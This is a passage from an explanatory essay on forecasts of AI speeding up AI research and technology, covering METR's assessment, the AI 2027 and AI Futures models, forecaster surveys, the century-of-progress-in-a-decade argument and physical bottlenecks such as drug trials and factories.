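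Less dramatic readings of the same data make Naam's estimate plausible again. If models from all developers are included and only 44% of the acceleration is credited to AI, the speedup is just under 1.2 and *s* is about 15%. The formula assumes that the loop has had time to take full effect. The loop is stronger than these figures imply if AI's help was still building up during the year, and weaker if the models gave researchers a single boost by becoming good enough at coding.

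Naam's doubt about benchmarks has held up better. AECI measures performance on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and METR is unsure how these scores relate to broader abilities. A model can get much better at implementing an experiment without getting better at choosing which one to run. AI systems had not yet made highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

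The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can't register further improvement, and the index then depends on the few benchmarks that remain difficult. METR warns that this is increasingly happening to Anthropic's index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a later study of publicly available models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If progress accelerates further, the existing tests may be too easy to show by how much.

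## What forecasting models and forecasters predict

Anthropic's records cover only about a year of faster progress, so any claim about the next few years has to come from a forecast. Forecasts of acceleration usually start with a series of milestones in AI's ability to do research. Forecasters estimate how much AI would speed up research at each milestone, then calculate how long it would take to reach the next.

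### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over AI research during 2027. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain's AI makes its software progress 1.5 times as fast, so the company does in a week what would otherwise take a week and a half.

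A supplement to the scenario gives the speedup in software progress at each later milestone, compared with research without AI. A superhuman coder does all of a company's programming and makes software progress 5 times faster. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also matches the best human researchers at deciding what to try, makes it 25 times faster. The speedup is 250 times for a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any human at AI research, and 2,000 times for general superintelligence.

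To turn these speedups into dates, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI. Dividing that time by the speedup gives the time needed with AI. Because the speedup keeps rising on the way, the calculation has to average over it. If it climbs from m to n by the same percentage for each unit of work done, a stretch that would take humans N years takes

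N × (1/m − 1/n) / ln(n/m)

years. For the stretch from superhuman coder to SAR, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.4 years.

| Stretch | Speedup in software progress | Years for humans alone | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 5 to 25 | 4 | 4.8 |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 25 to 250 | 19 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 250 to 2,000 | 95 | 1.9 |

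In this calculation, a total of 118 years of human research is done in about ten months. About two weeks before SAR, software progress reaches the 19-fold speedup needed for a tenfold speedup in overall progress.

The forecasters chose the multipliers largely by judgement, and halving them all would double the ten months to twenty. The starting multiplier of 5 matters most, because the first stretch takes almost half the time despite containing only 3% of the work. The largest multipliers are the hardest to believe, because by Amdahl's law a 250-fold speedup is impossible if even 0.5% of the work continues at its old speed.

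Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates, which they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion post by one of the team, suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, one faster than about four in five possible futures.

### Coding and research taste

In December 2025 the same group, now called the AI Futures Project, released the AI Futures Model, which calculates the speedup as it goes instead of fixing it at each milestone. Its inputs include forecasts of a leading company's computing power and human staff. In the model, better AI speeds up research, which improves software and so produces better AI. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Only some of these values come from data, and the rest are intuitive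 guesses.

The model divides research skill into two kinds, coding and research taste. Coding determines how quickly a company can carry out experiments. Research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results, determines how useful each experiment is. When compute for experiments is scarce, faster coding helps less and less, and taste becomes the main source of further speedup.

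The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers to do so. The original model used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the AI can complete about half the time. The forecasters guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then calculated how much effective compute it would take to reach it.

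The next stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Progress after that depends on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, describe the same balance, but with extra researchers in place of better judgement. In some simulations superintelligence follows SAR within months, and in others progress slows until the company gets more chips. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

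The new model put the median date for full automation of coding around 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the earlier model. Most of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, and new evidence about AI had a smaller effect.

Over the next few months, the forecasts shifted towards earlier dates again. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

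The time horizon was a weak basis for the model. The horizon may have to grow faster than exponentially, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. But nobody knows when that effect begins or how strong it is. Kwa found that this assumption alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

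In August the forecasters added two other methods. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the speedup AI gives to a company's software engineers. It measures how long the part of the uplift above 1 takes to double, and assumes that this part keeps doubling at the same rate. An uplift of 1.5 would then grow to 2, 3 and 5 at equal intervals. The other method uses AI companies' revenue. The forecast dates changed little, and Lifland and colleagues felt somewhat more confident in them.

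### A simpler model

Kwa wanted to know how much of the forecast depended on the AI Futures Model's complicated structure. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, has 8 parameters instead of 33 and leaves out both time horizons and research taste. Software efficiency S improves at the speed

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

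where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The powers α and ζ (zeta) measure how much research output depends on labour and on compute, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Kwa assumes that no task can substitute for another and that AI does its tasks so fast that they never hold up the work. People therefore spend all their time on the remaining tasks, which limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. If AI can do half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each of the others, and research labour in effect doubles. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, research labour in effect rises a hundredfold.

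The share that AI can do depends on effective compute, C × S:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly further gains automate the rest. The share of tasks AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model instead uses a curve for coding that would level off at 105%, so it reaches 100% at some point and humans have no coding left to do.

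Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Going from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. In the simulations, the median date for reaching 99% automation is late 2032.

Most of the progress in Kwa's model comes from existing trends. Software initially improves fivefold a year while compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If effective compute kept growing at that rate, middle values for the model's other quantities would give 99% automation around September 2031, about a year before Kwa's median. The median is later because new ideas become harder to find and compute growth slows, which together outweigh the help from AI.

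The model therefore predicts almost complete automation without much acceleration. In most simulations, software is between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. If efficiency kept growing fivefold a year, as it does today, software would be about two million times more efficient after nine years, which is within that range. Research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold over the same period, but much of this growth comes from more computing power, and ideas get harder to find as software improves.

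In this model, 99% automation gives a labour uplift of 100, but Kwa raises labour to a power of only about 0.1 to 0.35, well below Greenblatt's 0.55. At any given moment, software progress would therefore be only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would be without AI, short of a tenfold speedup.

Kwa deliberately chose several conservative assumptions, and suspects that current trends would still produce extremely powerful AI even if AI never developed superhuman research taste. Automation would reach 99% after 2036 only if it proceeded slowly and returns diminished steeply. Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

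### The revision of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues had calculated from the assessment that AI alone had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

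If METR's estimate is right, AI's speedup of overall progress was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters used their model to reconstruct the scenario's pace of progress, and found that the speedup reached 1.7 only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

Other forecasters had also expected the speedup to come later. In July, Kwa guessed that AI might double the pace of research, not counting growth in compute, within the next year or so. If software accounts for half to two thirds of AI progress, a 1.7-fold overall speedup means that the pace of software progress had already more than doubled by November.

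Lifland and colleagues estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each ECI point adds to the speedup of research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
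| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

They all concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data. Several rely on Anthropic's recent records, and the last uses the kind of self-reports that METR gave little weight. The earliest date depends on only those of Kokotajlo's simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, fewer than one in 25. Discarding the rest makes sense if the measured speedup is accurate, but so few matches could also mean that the measurement is wrong. METR would not have been surprised if the whole speedup, from all causes, were only 1.3-fold.

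The dates also depend on how quickly the speedup was growing. In one version of the forecast, Lifland and colleagues used only simulations in which AI's contribution was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, which gave a later date than using the November figure alone. In those simulations, the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it kept growing by the same percentage every six months, overall progress would be ten times faster around November 2027. If it instead rose by 0.5 every six months, that would take until early 2035, and two data points aren't enough to tell which pattern it is following.

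The forecasters don't know why their model was wrong. They tried changing its parameters and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations involves coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder stage. This seems plausible because, in December 2025, the model gave later dates mainly because it included smaller speedups before coding was fully automated, and the unexpected speedup came during that period.

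### Doubts about the revised dates

How soon SAR arrives depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires research taste. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the forecasters' model to split taste into two skills. The first is judging which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones. AI can practise this because the large experiment shows whether its judgement was right. The second is judging whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check.

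In the AI Futures Model, taste improves by three standard deviations of the spread among human researchers for each year of progress at 2025's pace. If both skills improve that fast, ronbodkin's version reaches TED-AI in June 2027. If judgement about usefulness improves by only half a standard deviation, TED-AI arrives 20 months later, in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, while the forecast also covers AI that outperforms experts in every other field. Many people with later forecasts already expect AI research to speed up but doubt that the gains will spread to other fields, and a faster pace at Anthropic does not address that doubt.

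Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers productive enough for an AI-driven doubling. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 91% of its compute for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, to giving up its AI. Tadepalli suspects the researchers would disagree.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of about 1.3 would make up for losing 30% of the compute. Tadepalli calculates that this uplift speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. However, the question measures only the uplift gained since GPT-5.2, so Tadepalli expects the total to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

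If better internal AI were decisive, a company that fell behind should find it very hard to catch up. Google DeepMind's public models did catch up in late 2026, although its measured research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI uplift has not been critical to progress so far, but acknowledges that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

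Some of the disagreement is fairly small. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Asking panels of forecasters

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked two groups about a threefold acceleration. The first group had 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The second had 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions outside AI.

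Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. To compare models with very different abilities, both groups were asked to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

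A threefold acceleration would increase effective compute about 2,500-fold each year, based on the growth rates used earlier. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, software would have to progress nearly six times as fast as before. The last two-year period that counts toward the forecast begins in January 2027. If progress ran at twice the old pace in 2027, it would have to average four times the old pace in 2028 to reach a threefold average over both years. A company could therefore double its pace in 2026, as METR estimates Anthropic did, without the forecast coming true.

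The groups disagreed less when METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median forecast was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Strong results on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027. The AI experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

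The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they were asked to assume a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought that such an acceleration would mean AI had matched humans in every area, whereas the superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention.

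These figures are weak evidence at best, since they come from only 18 participants. The experts weren't a representative sample of their field, some participants seem to have understood the questions differently, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave much later dates for a broader milestone, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities. Their median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Three years later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. The academics' answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability.

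### Who has been too slow

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared them with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

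The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most but still predicted only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September.

People who follow AI closely made similar mistakes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra expected progress somewhat faster than the long-run trend, and her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. But that measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

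These results are a reason to discount very distant dates like those in the 2023 survey. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because a forecaster can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating how much AI speeds up research. Companies might have bought more chips than forecasters expected, or found better training methods without AI's help. Either would raise benchmark scores sooner than predicted without strengthening the feedback loop.

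*AI 2027* overestimated progress on benchmarks but, if METR's estimate is right, underestimated how much AI would speed up research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 instead of fitting into 2027. AI's uplift to research was much further behind, at about 17% of what they had predicted. Nine months later, however, METR's estimate implied that the speedup was ahead of the scenario.

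Benchmarks can also mislead because AI's abilities vary widely between tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on large software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's usual tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's own work, the time horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

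The gap may be much larger when AI has to be more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. For *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

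This is strong evidence against using benchmark time horizons to predict when AI can do a researcher's whole job. It is weaker evidence against a speedup, because AI can save researchers a lot of time by doing short tasks well, even if it can't finish a long project alone.

Nobody has a long record of forecasting AI-driven acceleration, because there was very little of it before 2025. Kwa wanted to test the simpler model on earlier data but thought this was probably impossible for the same reason. The 2025 pilot's question about a threefold acceleration will be one of the first tests, as it has to resolve by the end of 2028.

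## The argument that a century of technology could arrive in a decade

Faster AI research doesn't automatically make the rest of science and technology faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could nevertheless bring a century of technological progress in a decade, even if AI research itself never takes off. The argument has five premises:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
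2. AI research effort grows many times over each year, at least 25-fold on the trends of early 2025.
3. AI research effort will probably match that of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps within one.
4. It will then keep growing several-fold a year for about another decade.
5. A century of progress in a decade takes roughly 600 to 1,000 times today's research effort, even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

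MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technology will arrive in a decade, provided companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. That decade starts soon after AI matches human researchers.

The third premise explains why such rapid growth could go almost unnoticed at first. If AI does 0.1% of all research, a 25-fold increase in its contribution raises the total by only 2.4%. If AI does half, the same increase makes the total 13 times larger.

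### How fast AI research effort grows

The 25-fold figure combines two trends. The price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years, a drop that MacAskill and Moorhouse round to tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends let companies run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year. Counting improvements made after a model's initial training would raise the figure to 75-fold.

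The price trend is the less certain of the two. To support it, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But one of their footnotes implies that halving the cost by making a language model smaller takes four times the effective training compute. By that rule, AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year, still far faster than human research effort grows.

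They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, because AI effort grows 2,400% a year and human effort grows 4%. Measured by doubling time, the ratio is only about 80, since AI effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make their projections by multiplying together the growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency and compute for running models. Two of their scenarios cover the decade from 2025, and two cover the decade after AI matches human researchers.

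| Scenario | Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Compute for running AI, per year | AI research effort, per year | Total over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2025, moderate | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× | 12× | 100 billion-fold |
| From 2025, rapid | 2.5× | 8× | 2.5× | 50× | 100 million billion-fold |
| After parity, conservative | No growth | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 10 million-fold |
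| After parity, aggressive | 2× | 5× | 2.5× | 25× | 100 trillion-fold |

The rapid and aggressive scenarios include AI improving its own software in a self-sustaining loop, and the other two don't. (MacAskill and Moorhouse's text gives the conservative total as ten billion-fold, but the growth rates in their table multiply to ten million.)

### How much effort a tenfold pace takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the growth equation used earlier for AI software to technology as a whole:

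growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The values λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 come from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed λ and estimated β from data on the US economy since 1930. These values put the returns to research effort, r, at only about 0.3, so better technology wouldn't speed itself up. The extra research effort has to come from growth in AI.

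With research effort growing 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, improving ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. To sustain that pace, effort then has to grow ten times as fast as before, at 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, to about 620 times its starting level.

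That assumes the first 21.5-fold increase happens overnight. If effort instead rises steadily from today's level, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it has to roughly double every year. Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 2.2-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, which they calculate is enough for more than 300 years of progress in the decade. The continuous-time equation gives about 280.

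### Why it doesn't need a software intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse see a roughly even chance that AI improving its own software will make progress accelerate. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this, because growth even in the conservative scenario is much faster than the argument needs. According to the equation, if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year with no additional chips, the decade would contain about 125 years of progress. It would contain about 80 years of progress if the number of running AIs doubled each year through additional compute alone.

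Both trends could slow down, however. The scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing, but Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms depended on larger training runs, so algorithms might improve much more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. The scenario also assumes that a power shortage stops training runs from growing while the compute for running models grows another thousandfold. These assumptions are compatible, since companies can spread running models over many sites more easily than a single training run, but the second is demanding. If chips kept giving 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, they would supply a factor of 20 over the decade, and the remaining factor of 50 would have to come from more spending. The revised web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also acknowledges that scaling could plausibly start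 to bring much smaller gains.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for limits from experiments and equipment. Their equation gives a slightly lower figure if physical inputs have a weight of 30% in research and don't grow. The conservative scenario still exceeds the 10,000-fold requirement by a factor of 1,000.

### Whether copies of an AI count as researchers

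This argument treats AI research effort as comparable to human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI effort by the number of human researchers working remotely who would contribute as much. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

But AI could reach that point without being able to replace researchers. If AI did half of every project instantly and people still had to do the other half, research would go twice as fast, and more AI wouldn't make it any faster. The argument depends on the stronger kind of parity that MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe, in which AI can do almost all of the thinking involved in research.

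Their example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, illustrates the difficulty. They estimate that it would have taken 300 billion hours of research to find by experiment what AlphaFold predicted in a year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is a year's work for 150 million people, or 15 times the world's roughly ten million researchers. AlphaFold has been very useful, but it didn't make technology as a whole advance 16 times faster. An AI's results can be worth far less than the human work it replaces would have cost, because nobody would have paid for most of that work.

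The comparison between growth rates is also uneven. It counts better chips and software as growth in AI effort, but it measures human effort only by the number of researchers, even though their tools improve every year too.

Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers, but acknowledge room for disagreement. Their equation already allows for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers make research only about 30 times faster. They think the true reduction could be smaller for AI. They cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent reduction among human researchers comes from less able people joining as the profession grows, which wouldn't happen with copies of an AI.

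Companies could also use their computing power to make AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. A 1999 chess match supports their point that ability can be worth more than numbers. Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. So even a huge population of AI researchers could achieve little if each lacked the necessary ability.

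### Returns outside the historical range

Bloom and colleagues' estimates come from a period of more than eighty years in which US research effort grew 23-fold. In the conservative scenario, effort grows by more than that in the first two years and eventually becomes ten million times larger, an increase whose effects nobody has observed.

The table shows how much the results depend on the discount for duplicated work. It applies the conservative scenario to the continuous equation, with β adjusted so that r, and therefore the historical growth rate, stays the same.

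| Effect of extra researchers | Years of progress in the decade after parity |
|---|---|
| λ = 1 (no duplication) | 310 |
| λ = 0.75 (MacAskill and Moorhouse's value) | 280 |
| λ = 0.5 | 220 |
| λ = 0.25 | 90 |
| Each doubling adds the same amount to the pace | 70 |

At least a century of progress would still fit into the decade if λ were as low as about 0.27, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that it is above 0.5.

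The argument holds up less well if the equation has the wrong form. The last row uses a model that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from a suggestion by Philip Trammell. In this model, more of the remaining work has to happen in sequence as the number of researchers grows. Each doubling of effort then adds about half the original pace, instead of multiplying the current pace. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress 13 times faster by the end of the decade, but only seven times faster on average over the decade.

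That calculation also ignores that ideas tend to get harder to find, which would lower the result further. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this model the case "no longer seems clear". The aggressive scenario would still produce about 130 years of progress before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. So if returns to parallel research fall this steeply, the argument probably does depend on AI rapidly improving its own software.

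### Whether research set the pace

Even if AI multiplied research as predicted, technology might not advance in proportion. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research isn't the main way AI will raise economic output. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* reports that their evidence includes an estimate that R&D has contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. If that contribution became ten times as large and the others stayed the same, productivity would grow 2.8 times as fast. For productivity to grow ten times as fast, research's contribution would have to become 46 times as large.

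This probably understates the importance of research, because some of the other growth comes from investment in machines that research made possible. But that investment takes more than researchers. Erdil and Barnett also point out that a researcher's job requires agency and keeping track of long projects, as well as reasoning. By the time AI can do the whole job, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and they expect automating those to be worth more.

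MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that institutions and culture also affect progress, but reply that few people would deny that more researchers produce more research. This establishes that research effort matters, but not that it determined the speed of progress over the last century. They are interested in scientific and intellectual advances of all kinds, rather than in forecasting economic growth, because these advances create political and ethical problems. But the numbers in their equation are based on productivity, so they are only a rough guide to how fast these advances would arrive.

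Recent evidence also challenges the usual explanation for falling research productivity, which is that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms produce more patents per unit of research than they used to. Firms that increase their patenting still become more productive, but average growth has declined after controlling for patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead.

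If so, this could either strengthen or weaken the argument. AI researchers would run out of good ideas more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, but part of the slowdown would have a cause that more research can't fix. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can patent small advances as well as large ones.

### Factories that build factories

Automating production could speed up growth more reliably than automating research. In the economic models that Trammell and Korinek examine, fully automating production greatly raises growth even without automated research, because machines can then make more machines. Automating research speeds up the shift to faster growth but may not be enough to cause it.

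Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If AI-controlled robots could do almost all skilled work, factories could produce the robots, power plants and chips needed for more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this growth an industrial explosion. In one of their examples, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and spend three quarters of their capacity doing so. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. In another example, a $100,000 robot works around the clock, does $250,000 worth of work a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months.

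*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) bases a more detailed estimate on US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, mainly because it could reinvest nearly everything it produced. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces. If the automated economy reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before a shortage of workers held it back.

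The first doubling would take much longer, because today's economy makes too few robots and machine tools. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. Robot production could grow faster. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a wartime-like surge in demand could double the output of established types of robot every 10 to 16 months. But a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

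Chips could also hold growth back. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version of Binder's calculation, pointed out that chipmaking is very complex and slow to expand, so extra spending might not speed it up enough. The reply was that chips make up only a small part of the capital needed and that manufacturers could compensate for long delays by building more capacity, but that the tables might hide a chip shortage inside a larger sector.

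MacAskill and Moorhouse think peak growth could eventually be much faster still. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week, which shows that complex machinery can copy itself quickly, though they note that industrial growth, unlike the growth of a fly population, can require planning permission.

An industrial explosion would supply research with more laboratories, equipment and computing power. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the equation that includes physical inputs, doubling those inputs every year would provide about half of the growth in effort needed to maintain a tenfold pace. If Binder is right about the transition, though, most of this help would come in the second half of the decade, and progress in the first few years would depend mainly on AI using existing laboratories and factories.

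## Experiments, trials and factories: what AI cannot easily hurry

Fields differ greatly in how long researchers have to wait for events in the outside world, but the argument for a century of progress in a decade treats technology as one quantity. A drug company has to wait to see whether patients get better, while a mathematician can finish a proof without any such delay. One drug's path to approval shows how much of the wait AI could remove.

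### One drug, from target to approval

Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on it, pick the most promising and improve them until one seems worth testing in people. Three phases of human trials follow animal tests. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly gave typical times and success rates for each stage.

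| Stage | Years | Share of drugs that succeed | How much faster thinking helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on the target | 1 | 80% | A lot |
| Choosing the most promising | 1.5 | 75% | A lot |
| Improving them | 2 | 85% | A lot, though chemists still have to make and test them |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 | 69% | A little |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% | A little |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% | A little |
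| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% | A little |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | Somewhat, with the paperwork |

The stages add up to 13.5 years, and AI already helps with the early ones. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. This work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22% and 35% of Claude's individual designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%.

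If AI made the first three stages instantaneous, the drug would still take nine years, so development would be 1.5 times faster. If review and launch also took no time, 7.5 years would remain, a speedup of 1.8 times. A tenfold speedup would mean getting from target to pharmacy in 16 months, less than a typical Phase I trial alone takes.

### Better candidates and fewer trials

AI could achieve more by improving the drugs that enter trials. By Paul and colleagues' figures, only about 12% of drugs that start Phase I reach the market. A company that tested one candidate at a time until one was approved would need 30 years on average. Doubling the success rate in Phase II would cut this to 18 years. If every candidate succeeded, it would take 8 years, nearly four times faster, even with trials as long as they are now.

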